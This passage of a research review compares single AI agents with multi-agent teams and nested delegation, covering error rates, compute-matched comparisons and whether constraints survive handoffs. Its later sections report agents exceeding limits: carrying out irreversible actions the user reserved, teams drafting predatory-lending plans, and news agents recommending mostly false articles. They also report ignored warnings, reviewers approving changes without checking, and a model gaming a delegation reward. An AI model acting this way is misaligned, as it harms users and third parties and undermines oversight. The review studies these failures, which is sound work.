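According to the study, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, a peer team 7.8 times, a hybrid team 5.1 times, and a team with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures can't mean that the teams failed that many times as often as a single agent. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed on every task would have only 1.9 times as many failures.

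Kim and colleagues give a task-level ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3. The ratio calculated from average success rates is 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for the orchestrated team, which performed almost the same as a single agent.

The larger numbers are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in execution traces. Independent agents have the highest value, which is odd because they don't coordinate and the paper's error counts record no coordination failures for them. The researchers also used one value per architecture across all six benchmarks, so the equation can't separate the effect of error amplification from the effects of other differences between the five designs.

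Error amplification had no significant effect on performance by itself (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools. Its combination with the single agent's score was significant (p = 0.022), but not after the researchers corrected for testing 19 terms. The error amplification multiples don't reliably indicate how many mistakes reach the user, though an orchestrator that checks its subagents' work may well catch mistakes.

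Kim and colleagues also measured a type of error more closely related to intent, "context omissions", where an agent ignores something established earlier that its current step requires. The baseline rate was between 15.8% and 25.2%. It was 24.1% for independent agents, 11.2% for the peer team and 8.3% for the orchestrated team. If this is right, one layer of delegation can reduce how much relevant information agents overlook, despite the extra handoffs.

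The count does not measure constraint retention, because it does not distinguish a limit set by the user from a fact the agent found two steps ago. More communication also isn't always better. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, came to 12.4% in the hybrid team and 1.8% with an orchestrator alone.

### Equal amounts of thinking

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave each system the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. They tested models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families on questions that require linking several facts.

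They begin with an argument from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages made from the context can't contain more information about the answer than the context itself. An ideal single agent could always write the same messages to itself and then answer as the team would, so it can never do worse.

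The result assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, but real models overlook things in long or cluttered text. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that teams will catch up as the context gets harder to use. The inequality also no longer applies if subagents open documents that would never fit in one window, because their messages then contain information that the single agent doesn't have. This second limitation matters more for Anthropic's system than the first.

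In the experiments, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest. With 500 thinking tokens, it averaged 39.0%, two agents debating averaged 38.0%, and a chain of agents that solved the question in steps averaged 37.6%. A planner that assigned subtasks to parallel workers, the design closest to an orchestrator with subagents, averaged 34.2%. With only 100 tokens, debate scored 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because the models could hardly reason with so few tokens.

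The margins are mostly small. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's reanalysis, teams were ahead in 32 of 96 comparisons from this study and trailed by 0.7 percentage points on average. "Outperform" in the title is therefore a little strong, though the cheaper system is the better choice in a tie. Even this form of matching was imperfect, since a single Gemini agent produced far less visible reasoning than the requested budget, while a team produced more because it made several calls. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% alone and 66% in both the chain and the debate, and the extra reasoning may explain some of the difference.

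### Better ways to spend the same budget

Many studies compare a team with a single agent that answers once, but a user with money for five agents could also ask one model the same question five times and take the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reexamined nine published studies with this alternative in mind. One of them, by Choi and colleagues, covered 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time. A majority vote on five agents' opening answers was right 74.7% of the time, and debate among the agents lowered this to 71.5%.

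In 123 comparisons across the nine studies, a team beat a single attempt and the researchers also tested repeated attempts. In 53 of these, the team did not beat the repeated attempts. Teams trailed by an average of 4.2 percentage points when the alternative had several attempts or a matched resource, and by 1.2 points in the comparisons with matched resources alone. Six of the nine studies set out to check claims about teams sceptically, so these averages come from a selected group of papers.

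Most of this evidence concerns debates about questions with short answers. Delegation is different because a majority vote can't settle on a result from five attempts at a task like a billing migration. For longer work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests comparing the team with several independent attempts plus one call that reads them all and selects or combines the results.

The paper also includes a new experiment that is more relevant to keeping a user's intent, because each agent knew only part of what mattered. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of the six criteria that favoured the right one. After a debate, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing. A single agent that saw all ten criteria was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate.

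The agents failed largely because they did not say what they knew. All of them mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of the cases. If only one agent in a peer team knows about the EU rule, it has to bring the rule up for the team to follow it. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current systems. But the experiment shows how much a group can lose when information is spread among its members, even if they can talk as much as they like.

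Agents can also agree on a wrong answer. In a separate test on exam questions, debating agents ended up unanimous and wrong 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for five agents that answered separately. An orchestrator should therefore be cautious about accepting a result because all its subagents agree, particularly if they have read one another's answers.

### When spending more is the purpose

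A team can spend more on a hard problem than one agent can, so a larger token bill doesn't prove that the team is wasteful. Builders of agent teams might object that matching compute takes away this reason for having a team. But the extra money could also pay for more attempts or a stronger model, and the objection doesn't show that a team is the best use of it.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* keeps the model, tools and available information the same across designs but lets each design use as many tokens as it needs, on the grounds that an equal budget would cut some designs short and pad others. Five kinds of team, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. The score was the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better.

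An orchestrator with specialists scored 0.162 (lower is better) and used about 49,000 tokens per market. Three independent forecasters whose answers were averaged scored 0.159 with about 15,000 tokens. The best design, a chain of three stages, scored 0.153 with about 55,000. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and no team beat the market's score of 0.152. The study didn't test a single agent, so it can't show whether any team was worth using instead of one, but it does show that using three times as many tokens doesn't always improve the forecast.

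Results may also depend on which agents use the stronger models. In Kim and colleagues' web research tests, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents beat a strong orchestrator with weak subagents by two to five points in all three model families. Cursor and others instead use an expensive planner with cheap workers. The differences are small for a test of 100 tasks, and finding facts on the web is unlike building a database, so developers have reason to test both arrangements.

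A large enough job could still make delegation the cheaper option. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, calculates where that point might lie, using a formal model and measurements from existing traces. Suppose a task involves N findings, such as files read or facts retrieved, and k levels of agents summarise them. A single agent has k = 1, and an orchestrator with subagents has k = 2. The expected number of findings that reach the final answer is

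Y = C^k · μ^(k−1) · N^(1−δ)

Here C is the chance that a finding survives one summary (estimated at 0.571), μ is the chance that an agent does the work its brief describes (0.939), and δ describes how agents overlook more as their material grows (0.34). The δ factor is the same however the work is divided, so in this model small, clean contexts don't prevent the losses that occur in one long context. With the same findings to process, adding a layer of subagents leaves 53.6% as many in the final answer.

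But the layer also saves money, because a single agent keeps rereading its growing history. In the data, the single agent's cost rises roughly as N^1.39. For what one agent costs to process 403 findings, an orchestrated team could process about 1,040, but after losses, either would deliver about 30 in the final answer. The single agent is better value on smaller jobs, and the team on larger ones.

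The figure of 403 is much less exact than it looks. The estimate of C counts a search result as lost if the agent's next turn doesn't mention it, even if the result was useless. The estimate of μ comes from the MAST traces and uses the whole category of inter-agent misalignment. About two fifths of that category is agents acting against their own reasoning, which isn't a failure to understand a brief, so μ shouldn't replace the invented 3% loss per handoff in the compounding formula. The model also gives all findings equal weight, but a user may care far more about one line on data location than about thirty other facts.

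Even so, the calculation suggests that most everyday jobs are too small to need a team. The 7,244 recorded sessions had a median of 22 tool results in Claude Code and 40 in Codex. The model estimates that 4.5% of sessions were above the threshold, with a range of 0.7% to 11.3% under other plausible settings. In practice, 7.8% of the sessions used a subagent, and none of those subagents started another.

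## Experiments that vary the depth of delegation

None of the teams in Kim and colleagues' comparison had a second layer of orchestrators, so evidence about deeper systems has to come from experiments that add layers on purpose. Researchers published several in 2026, most of which set a maximum depth and let the agents decide how much of it to use. Those results therefore show what happens when agents are allowed to nest.

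### How a model calls itself

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposed a way for a model to work on text too long for its context window. The software stores the text as a variable in a Python session, and the model writes short programs to inspect it. Suppose a user wants to know how many of 50,000 customer emails complain about a late invoice. The model might print the first few emails to learn their format, cut the text into a hundred pieces, and call a copy of itself to count the complaints in each piece. A line of code then adds up the hundred counts.

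Each call is a handoff, and its instruction is a brief. By default, the copies are plain model calls that can't write programs or call further copies, so the system has a depth of 1.

Zhang and colleagues report that the method can handle inputs more than ten times longer than the model's context window. With GPT-5, the method's median gain across the benchmarks was 26% over a system that summarises its history as it goes, and 13% over Claude Code, at comparable cost. Zhang and colleagues left deeper recursion to later work.

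### A second layer for searching and counting

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of that study with two open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and added a depth of 2, where each copy gets its own Python session and can make its own calls. The first task, S-NIAH, hides one phrase in a long irrelevant text. The second, OOLONG, requires the model to classify almost every entry in a list and then answer a question about the totals, such as whether one label is more common than another.

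| Task | Model | No recursion | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH (search) | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| S-NIAH (search) | Kimi K2 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| OOLONG (classify and count) | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| OOLONG (classify and count) | Kimi K2 | 86.6% | 60% | 55% |

Depth 2 never beat depth 1, and the plain model did best in three of the four rows. But each figure comes from a single run on 20 questions, so DeepSeek's drop from 85% at depth 1 to 70% at depth 2 is a difference of three questions. Even if depth 2 missed the same three questions as depth 1 and three more, chance alone would put all three extra misses at the same depth 25% of the time.

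The increase in time is too large to be chance. DeepSeek averaged 3.6 seconds per search question without recursion, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Kimi K2 took up to 545.5 seconds per question at depth 2. Token use rose sharply at depth 1 but did not always rise again at depth 2. DeepSeek's average on the search task fell from 25,200 tokens at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2. Wang thinks some runs crashed early and others got stuck in slow loops. In one OOLONG run, DeepSeek spent over twelve minutes producing fewer than 12,000 tokens while it kept rechecking answers it already had.

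DeepSeek's 0% on OOLONG without recursion is misleading. Wang read the outputs and saw that the model had found the answers but had written long explanations instead of using the required format, such as "Answer: number". The jump to 42.1% with recursion may therefore reflect better formatting more than better reasoning. The format is one of the few explicit constraints in the experiment. DeepSeek broke it without any handoffs, and Kimi K2 broke it at depths 1 and 2 by returning a line of Python code instead of the answer.

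One failure at depth 2 looks more like a bad handoff. DeepSeek had to report the "magic numbers" hidden in a text, and it answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because atomic nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are especially stable. Wang concludes that deep recursion weakens a model's attention to the text, but a copy of the model that received the question without the text would have made the same mistake, since it could only answer from its training. The question also asked for the magic numbers "for unknown", as if the software had failed to fill in a name, and such a vague request would be easy to misread without the text.

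The first step in the table, from no recursion to depth 1, also gives the model two things at once, a Python session and the ability to call copies of itself. Some of the loss on the search task may come from writing programs for a job that needs none. The OOLONG inputs, at about 1,000 to 65,000 tokens, were short enough for Kimi K2 to do well by reading them directly, whereas Zhang and colleagues designed the method for much longer texts.

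### Depth and team size varied separately

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of agents and the depth of delegation separately, to distinguish the effect of depth from that of extra agents. Its system, SAIGE, begins with one agent and starts a subagent only where it predicts that the task divides cleanly.

The paper defines a clean division by representing a run as a graph. An arrow connects an earlier step to a later one if the later step would go noticeably worse without it. A "bridge" is an arrow whose removal would split the graph in two. In the billing migration, suppose the work on archived invoices affects the rest of the job only through a final row count. That row count is a bridge, so a subagent can do the archive work and report one number. Converting the database schema is different because many later steps refer back to details of the schema.

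Yuan and colleagues varied both limits on two benchmarks, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Deep Research Bench II scores research reports against criteria taken from expert reports. AgentIF-OneDay measures how well agents follow instructions in everyday tasks. The limit on the number of agents includes the top agent, so some combinations of the two limits are impossible.

| Maximum number of agents | Research: depth 1 | Research: depth 2 | Research: depth 3 | Everyday: depth 1 | Everyday: depth 2 | Everyday: depth 3 |
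|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.2 | – | – | 62.5 | – | – |
| 3 | 55.0 | 54.1 | – | 69.3 | 67.9 | – |
| 4 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 52.2 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 5 | 52.9 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.3 | 58.3 | 58.8 |
| 6 | 53.7 | 48.9 | 49.1 | 64.0 | 60.2 | 56.8 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that greater depth does not reliably help, which is a cautious reading of their results. Depth 1 scored higher than depth 2 in all eight comparisons, by an average of 1.7 points on research and 4.9 points on everyday tasks. Adding a third layer lowered the score further in four of six comparisons and raised it by less than half a point in the other two.

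The deeper systems also used more tokens, so a smaller token budget can't explain why they did worse. With up to four agents, the everyday tasks took 185 million input tokens at depth 1, 261 million at depth 2 and 272 million at depth 3.

The number of bridges probably explains this. The everyday tasks averaged 2.82 bridges, which divide a task into about four parts, and one orchestrator with three subagents can cover four parts. A system that divides the task further has to cut between parts that still depend on one another. Yuan and colleagues found that such misplaced cuts can leave a subagent waiting for information that never arrives.

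The exact numbers may not be reliable, because the table has one score per setting and no margins of error. The team had also chosen depth 1 and four agents as the default after pilot experiments, so SAIGE may be better tuned for that setting than for the others.

Even the deeper versions could beat a single agent. At depth 3 with up to four agents, SAIGE scored 52.2 on research and 63.2 on everyday tasks, compared with 51.5 and 53.6 for a single agent. But Yuan and colleagues varied depth only on these two benchmarks, where delegation helped. On two programming benchmarks, they tested SAIGE only at depth 1, and it did about as well as a single agent, scoring 75.5 against 76.7 on command-line tasks and 49.2 against 48.7 on building a code repository. Their results therefore have little bearing on the large software projects for which Cursor built its nested planners.

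### Models trained to delegate

Wang and Yuan's team gave existing models a new way to work. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained models to use it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. One model played every role in the tree, and each agent received the reward

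R = s + λ · (average s of its direct subagents)

Here s is a score between 0 and 1 for how well an agent completed the task in its brief, and λ sets the size of the bonus for delegating well. For most of training, λ was 0 because the models already delegated enough.

When the researchers based the bonus on the number of successful subagents instead of their average success, the model learned to start many subagents on easy, unnecessary jobs, and its success rate collapsed after about 40 training steps.

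The next table compares the trained recursive agents with single agents with the same kind of training. The times are averages over tasks on which both succeeded or, for Oolong-Real, tasks on which both earned some credit.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Recursive agent | Depth used in successful runs | Time (single / recursive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth (crafting game) | 73% | 96% | Rises with difficulty | 36 s / 20 s |
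| Oolong-Real (long transcripts) | 0.203 | 0.320 | Almost always 1 | 13 s / 175 s |
| DeepDive (web research) | 24% | 40% | 2.9 where both succeeded, 4 where only the recursive agent did | 13 s / 233 s |

The crafting game gives the best evidence that deep delegation can work. An agent has to make an item whose ingredients may themselves need crafting, up to nine levels deep. Training used only tasks with four to six levels and capped the delegation depth at six. The recursive agent succeeded on 88% of tasks with seven to nine levels, compared with 20% for the single agent, and delegated more deeply than it had in training.

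The single agent still trailed the recursive agent when it had 25 attempts at each hard task. At least one attempt succeeded on 48% of the tasks, although the single agent took about twice as many steps as the recursive agent. On hard tasks that both solved, the recursive agent used 1.2 million tokens and the single agent used 8.6 million, because the single agent reread its growing history at every step. With caching, most of that rereading would take little computation.

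But this game suits deep delegation unusually well. The recipes already form a tree, and a brief is just a list of items and exact quantities, such as four planks, so little can get lost in a handoff. The researchers also limited each agent in the recursive runs to 25 steps, so a long task required delegation, though not necessarily several layers of it.

On the transcripts, the model could use two layers but almost always used one. Each agent needed to read only its own piece of the transcript, and the top agent could combine the answers. In another test, where one email usually contained the answer, learning was faster at first with recursion, but the single agent caught up.

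The DeepDive results are harder to interpret. Each question requires a chain of web searches, each depending on what the last one found. The recursive agent answered 20 of the 50 test questions correctly (40%), and the single agent answered 12 (24%). On the questions that only the recursive agent solved, the average depth was 4, which was also the limit. Almost all of those runs must therefore have reached the limit, and some might have gone deeper without it.

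The extra depth may not have produced the extra answers, because a model may delegate more on hard questions whether or not that helps. To find out, Gandhi and colleagues would have had to run the same trained model on the same questions with its depth limited to 1.

The extra compute may matter more than the depth. On questions that both agents solved, the recursive agent took about 18 times as long and used 28 times as many tokens. It could run only 1.6% of its delegations in parallel, compared with 84% in the crafting game. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the gain to spending more compute on harder questions. They compared recursion with repeated attempts on the other two benchmarks but not on this one, so a single agent with an equal budget might have closed some of the gap.

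### Worked examples in place of training

*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes DOLORES, a system that calls itself several levels deep without special training. For each benchmark, the developers wrote five to ten examples of how to break a task into small steps and put them in the prompt. DOLORES then writes short programs that can call a model for simple judgements or DOLORES itself for harder subproblems.

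DOLORES was tested with three older open-weight models on four benchmarks, and it beat every rival system in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations. It used 12.9 times as many tokens on average. To check whether the extra tokens explained the advantage, the developers gave the strongest rival on each benchmark a matching token budget for repeated attempts and a majority vote. Voting changed the rivals' scores by at most 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, and DOLORES stayed ahead.

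Without the examples, scores fell by about 70% on average. When the developers replaced them with general written advice about dividing tasks, the system did even worse than with no guidance. These models could use recursion after seeing how to divide similar tasks, but could not work out a good division by themselves.

Across 14,148 runs, the average maximum depth was 2.9, and only 12 runs went deeper than 10. The average was nearly the same for the smallest model (8 billion parameters) as for the largest (70 billion). Because the developers did not vary the depth, these figures don't establish that three layers work better than one, only that deep runs usually end by themselves.

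### Why the results differ

Wang, Yuan and colleagues, and Gandhi and colleagues all count handoffs starting from zero at the top agent, as this report does, so differences in counting don't explain their different results. Only the DOLORES figures are ambiguous, because they are reported without a definition of the first level. If the count starts at 1, an average depth of 2.9 means 1.9 handoffs.

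Gandhi and colleagues point to training as the explanation, and note that earlier work, including Wang's, had failed to get good results beyond depth 1. Training probably matters, but DOLORES did well with examples alone, so the underlying requirement may be that the model can divide the kind of task it is given.

Using a newer model doesn't seem to be enough to solve the problem. Yuan and colleagues used a version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro released in August 2026, and it still did worse with a second layer. Developers have begun to train models for delegation, but mostly for a single layer. Gandhi and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, which was trained with an orchestrator directing subagents that could not start subagents of their own. A model trained this way could do well at depth 1 and still handle depth 2 badly.

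The structure of the task also matters, even for a trained model. Counting labels or reading a transcript needs to be split into pieces only once, so a second layer of delegation has nothing useful to divide. The crafting game has levels within levels, which a further layer can still divide.

These results suggest that limiting delegation to one layer does not reduce capability on tasks that need to be split only once, and in Yuan and colleagues' tests the limit improved scores. The limit might reduce capability on deeply nested tasks, but nobody in this group of studies has measured that, because the researchers who varied the depth limit used models without special training, and those who trained a model let it choose its own depth.

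### When a subproblem depends on something outside it

Recursion can help even when everything fits in one context window, because a fresh context leaves out distracting material. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained small networks to evaluate arithmetic expressions. One kind read all the working so far, while the other read only the subproblem it was solving and the answers to any smaller subproblems.

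Both networks were almost perfect on expressions like those in training, but the network with isolated subproblems did much better on longer ones. When the working was 1.25 to 1.5 times the longest training length, it was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the other network. At more than five times the longest training length, the scores were 76.4% and 9.7%. The network with isolated subproblems also stayed accurate when subproblems were nested more deeply than in training.

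The researchers traced the failures to shortcuts. In one test, they arranged the training examples so that the final answer always matched a value from deep in the intermediate steps. The network with access to everything learned to copy that value. When the two no longer matched, it was right only 7% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the isolated network, which had never received the value.

This supports Lin's argument about Cursor's planners and workers, that an agent works better when it sees only what its job requires. But the researchers assume that the correct answer to a subproblem depends only on the subproblem's own description. That holds for arithmetic, where double(2) is always 4, but not for "set up nightly backups", where the right region depends on the EU rule the user typed two handoffs earlier. The isolation that protects the arithmetic network from a misleading number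 would also keep that rule from the backup agent.

Most of the benchmarks in these experiments have no such rule. Their tasks require a phrase, a count, a fact or a crafted item, so there are almost no constraints for a system to lose.

AgentIF-OneDay comes closest to measuring whether agents keep the user's intent, since it scores them on following instructions and includes penalty items. Yuan and colleagues report only a total score, so the fall from 71.8 at depth 1 to 63.2 at depth 3 could partly reflect agents breaking instructions, but it could equally reflect missing or incorrect content.

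The same gap affects how these systems learn where to divide the work. In Yuan and colleagues' graph, one step depends on another only if removing the earlier one lowers the expected score. If the score ignores where customer data is stored, the EU rule adds no dependencies to the graph, and a subagent appears able to handle the backups without knowing the rule. If the score included the rule, every step that stores data would depend on it, and there would be fewer places to divide the task cleanly.

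Gandhi and colleagues' reward has a related weakness, because a subagent earns it by completing the task in its brief. If the brief asks only for nightly backups, a subagent that sends them to Virginia still completes its task, and the agent that left out the EU rule may receive a bonus for delegating successfully. The top agent's reward could correct this, but only if whoever grades the final result checks which region the backups went to.

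## Whether constraints survive delegation

In 2026 several groups of researchers built experiments that score whether a system completes a task separately from whether it obeys the limits on that task. A system that moved the billing database to Virginia would get a good mark for completing the move and a bad one for breaking a limit.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers and their collaborators, is the broadest comparison of single agents with teams. It covers 12 tasks, each given to one agent and to a team running on the same model. In every task, the most profitable solution conflicts with an ethical limit.

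### The consultancy and the software team

Ten of the tasks take place in an AI consultancy that writes proposals for clients. Each resembles conduct that led a US federal agency to act against a company. In one, a bank wants to raise its profit on consumer lending by 25% within 18 months. The bank mentions that its most profitable customers are often lower-income households and minority communities, who extend their loans and pay late fees. This task resembles a lending-discrimination case that Countrywide Financial settled for $335 million.

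The consultancy's agents worked as managers, specialists and interns and emailed one another. The communication director agent wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to imagine the colleagues' discussion before writing, so that role-play alone would not explain a difference between the two setups.

The other two tasks involve software. In the first, the system has to recommend 50 news articles that attract as many views as possible, from a collection where false articles tend to get more views. In the second, it has to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. A project manager divides the work among coding agents, which approve one another's changes.

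Seven language models from different companies graded the proposals. They scored business value with a rubric from consulting competitions and ethics with eight criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. The researchers could assess the software tasks without judges by running the code and counting views, false articles, costs and missed sepsis cases.

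With Claude Opus 4.1, the consultancy teams scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business and 0.48 lower on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences were smaller in the software tasks. Teams scored 0.16 higher on business and 0.15 lower on ethics in the hospital task, and 0.09 higher and 0.14 lower in the news task.

Single agents also refused more often, and a refusal earns a high ethics score without helping the client. When Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original 1-to-7 scale, so more than three quarters of it remained. Single agents that wrote the requested proposal still averaged 5.75 for ethics.

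Language models may give higher scores to cautious wording, so the researchers also asked crowdworkers to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. The crowdworkers did not know which system had written each proposal. They gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, a smaller gap than the model graders' 0.85 and 0.42. Only one person rated each proposal, so the study can't show how much raters would have agreed.

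### Two ways to lose a limit

Shen and colleagues identify two mechanisms from the transcripts, though they don't count how often each occurred. The first is the division of work. An agent with a narrow subtask focuses on it and tends to drop any limit the manager didn't write into the assignment. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those that prepared financial projections or searched the web did their parts without comment.

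In the bank task, one of the single agents refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed transparent loans and financial education instead. Its proposal scored 7 out of 7 on ethics and 2 on business. A team proposed seeking new customers in postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles. It also planned documents to defend the practice to regulators. The team's proposal scored 2.5 on ethics and 5.5 on business.

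The news task has a clearer example, because its written requirements allowed no more than 5% of the recommended articles to be false. In one run, the single agent repeated the 5% limit in its documentation and wrote code that ranked suspicious articles lower, but 20% of its recommendations were still false. The team wrote the target as "below 20%" in its documentation. Its code then ranked suspicious articles higher, and 88% of its recommendations were false.

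The researchers explain that different agents wrote the documentation and the code, and that neither could see the other's work. But the coding agents shared a codebase, so either could have opened the other's file. The code would also make sense if it ranked articles for human moderators, who would want to see the most suspicious ones first. The agent that wrote it may have misunderstood what the ranking was for, which would be a fault in the handoff rather than a sign that it had abandoned the goal of limiting misinformation.

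The systems' approaches to the task followed the same pattern. Of 50 single-agent runs, 30 combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters, while 37 of 50 team runs relied on the language model alone.

The second mechanism is that nobody acts on a warning. When consultancy agents objected to a proposal, colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The agent that assembled the final proposal therefore heard mostly from agents that were willing to continue. In a software run, one agent devised an article-selection method that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had itself written a more balanced algorithm but approved the change without pointing out the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and signed off.

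In those cases, some of the agents already knew about the problem but had no power to stop the others, so a longer brief wouldn't have helped.

### One agent or several

The researchers also sampled 90 consultancies, each a team of 3 to 16 agents with varying roles, to find out whether the type of organisation mattered. Some were hierarchies, some had a central agent connected to all the others, some were peer teams and some were randomly connected. Structure made little difference. Hierarchies and teams with a central agent scored slightly lower on both business and ethics, so their worse behaviour did not bring better business results.

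In the software tasks with Opus 4.1, single agents had ethics scores of about 0.95, while teams scored about 0.75 to 0.85, whether they had two, four or eight agents.

This is some of the most direct evidence on whether flattening a team helps preserve its constraints, and it suggests that flattening helps very little. But "hierarchy" in this experiment refers to which agents could email which others. The researchers did not count how many times the client's request was rewritten before it reached the agent doing the work, so a three-layer chain of briefs could still behave differently from a single layer. They also told some agents in these 90 teams to ignore ethics, and the share of agents without that instruction affected the scores too.

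The choice of model mattered a great deal. When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly closed in two of the three settings:

| Setting | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 | Teams' business advantage, Opus 4.1 | Teams' business advantage, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 | 0.550 | 0.062 |
| Hospital | 0.154 | 0.007 | 0.163 | 0.013 |
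| News | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.087 | 0.098 |

The teams' business advantage disappeared along with the ethics gap. In the consultancy, the newer model raised the teams' ethics score by about 0.50 and cut their business score by about 0.58. The teams seem to have become safer largely by giving clients less of what they asked for. A few teams still wrote proposals, on an election campaign and a car plant in Detroit, that scored very low on ethics.

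In the news task, Opus 4.5 improved single agents and teams by the same amount, so the gap between them did not change. The researchers report that ethics scores in the software tasks fell as Opus 4.5 teams grew to eight agents. That is hard to reconcile with the near-zero gap in the hospital task, unless most of the decline came from the news task.

The gaps between single agents and teams were about as large for Claude Sonnet 4 as for Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. GPT-5 mini's teams often failed to send emails in the right format, so its single agents did better at business. Because Anthropic's constitution is an odd standard for OpenAI's models, the researchers also graded them with a rubric based on OpenAI's Model Spec, which showed a gap in only some scenarios, including the bank's. Working in teams therefore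 weakens ethical limits in some models, but not in all.

### Whose intent the teams lost

The consultancy teams mostly broke Anthropic's rules, not the client's. The bank wanted more profit from certain customers and a way to answer accusations of predatory lending. The team planned how to get the profit and supplied the paperwork to answer the accusations. If intent means what the client wrote, the team followed it more closely than the agent that refused.

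A client's intent usually goes beyond the stated goal. Most companies that hire a consultant assume the advice will keep them out of court, but few would write that down. The teams served the stated goal and dropped this implied limit, so the two parts of intent fidelity moved in opposite directions. A single score for "doing what the user wanted" would obscure this difference and depend on how much weight the scorer gave each part.

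The client also may not have held the implied limit, since the bank had described the vulnerable customers as an opportunity. The consultancy scores are therefore better evidence of whether a developer's rules survive in a team than of whether a user's constraints do. The news task is better evidence about user constraints, because the user had written the 5% limit into the requirements.

### Stated limits at three depths

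Xu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by testing limits the user states outright. Their 600 office tasks cover finance, healthcare, law and five other fields. In each task, the user reserves three to five actions for later approval. For example, the user might ask an agent to prepare vendor payments but not issue them. Almost all of the reserved actions (99%) are irreversible.

Five models did the tasks alone, in peer teams and in supervisor trees of depth 1, 2 and 3. The table gives averages over the five models.

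| System | Finished all the required work | User's limit weakened or missing for an acting agent | Carried out a reserved action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | – | 0.4% |
| Peer team of eight | 85.7% | 9.9% | 0.6% |
| Depth 1, two workers | 93.9% | 14.7% | 2.7% |
| Depth 2, four workers | 98.1% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Depth 3, eight workers | 98.6% | 12.9% | 19.8% |

Retention, measured as the share of tasks in which no agent carries out a reserved action, falls from 97.3% at depth 1 to 88.3% at depth 2 and 80.2% at depth 3. The second layer of delegation raises completion by 4.2 points and violations by 9. The third raises completion by another half a point and violations by another 8.1. A user who cares about the reserved actions would probably stop at one layer, and one who cares a great deal might not delegate at all.

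The number of agents doesn't explain the increase, because the peer team of eight had as many working agents as the tree of depth 3 but almost never carried out a reserved action. However, with DeepSeek V4 Flash, peer teams sent sensitive information to the wrong audience in 14% to 18% of tasks, more often than the same model's supervisor trees with ordinary workers.

### Why the deeper trees broke more limits

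The values in the third column of the table don't rise with depth, so the extra violations can't come from briefs losing more of the user's limits. Xu and colleagues conclude that added layers mainly create more opportunities to violate a limit that is already missing from the briefs.

Their results for individual models fit this explanation poorly. With Qwen3.7 Plus at depth 3, the user's limit was weakened or missing in 1.3% of tasks, but agents carried out a reserved action in 33.5%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.0% and 23.0%. In nearly all of those violations, the limit had apparently reached the agents intact. A language model judged whether each limit had survived, and it missed about 17% of the losses in a check against human labels, which is far too few to account for the difference.

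The agents' instructions may be part of the reason. The single agent was told that it was responsible for staying within the user's request. Workers were told to use every relevant tool that their brief implied, and supervisors were told to call any tool that still seemed useful before finishing. Both were also told to stay within their brief or the visible request, but their instructions emphasized completing the work. Three agents had such instructions at depth 1, and fifteen had them at depth 3. An experiment that gave every agent the same wording about the user's limits would show how much of the effect comes from the architecture.

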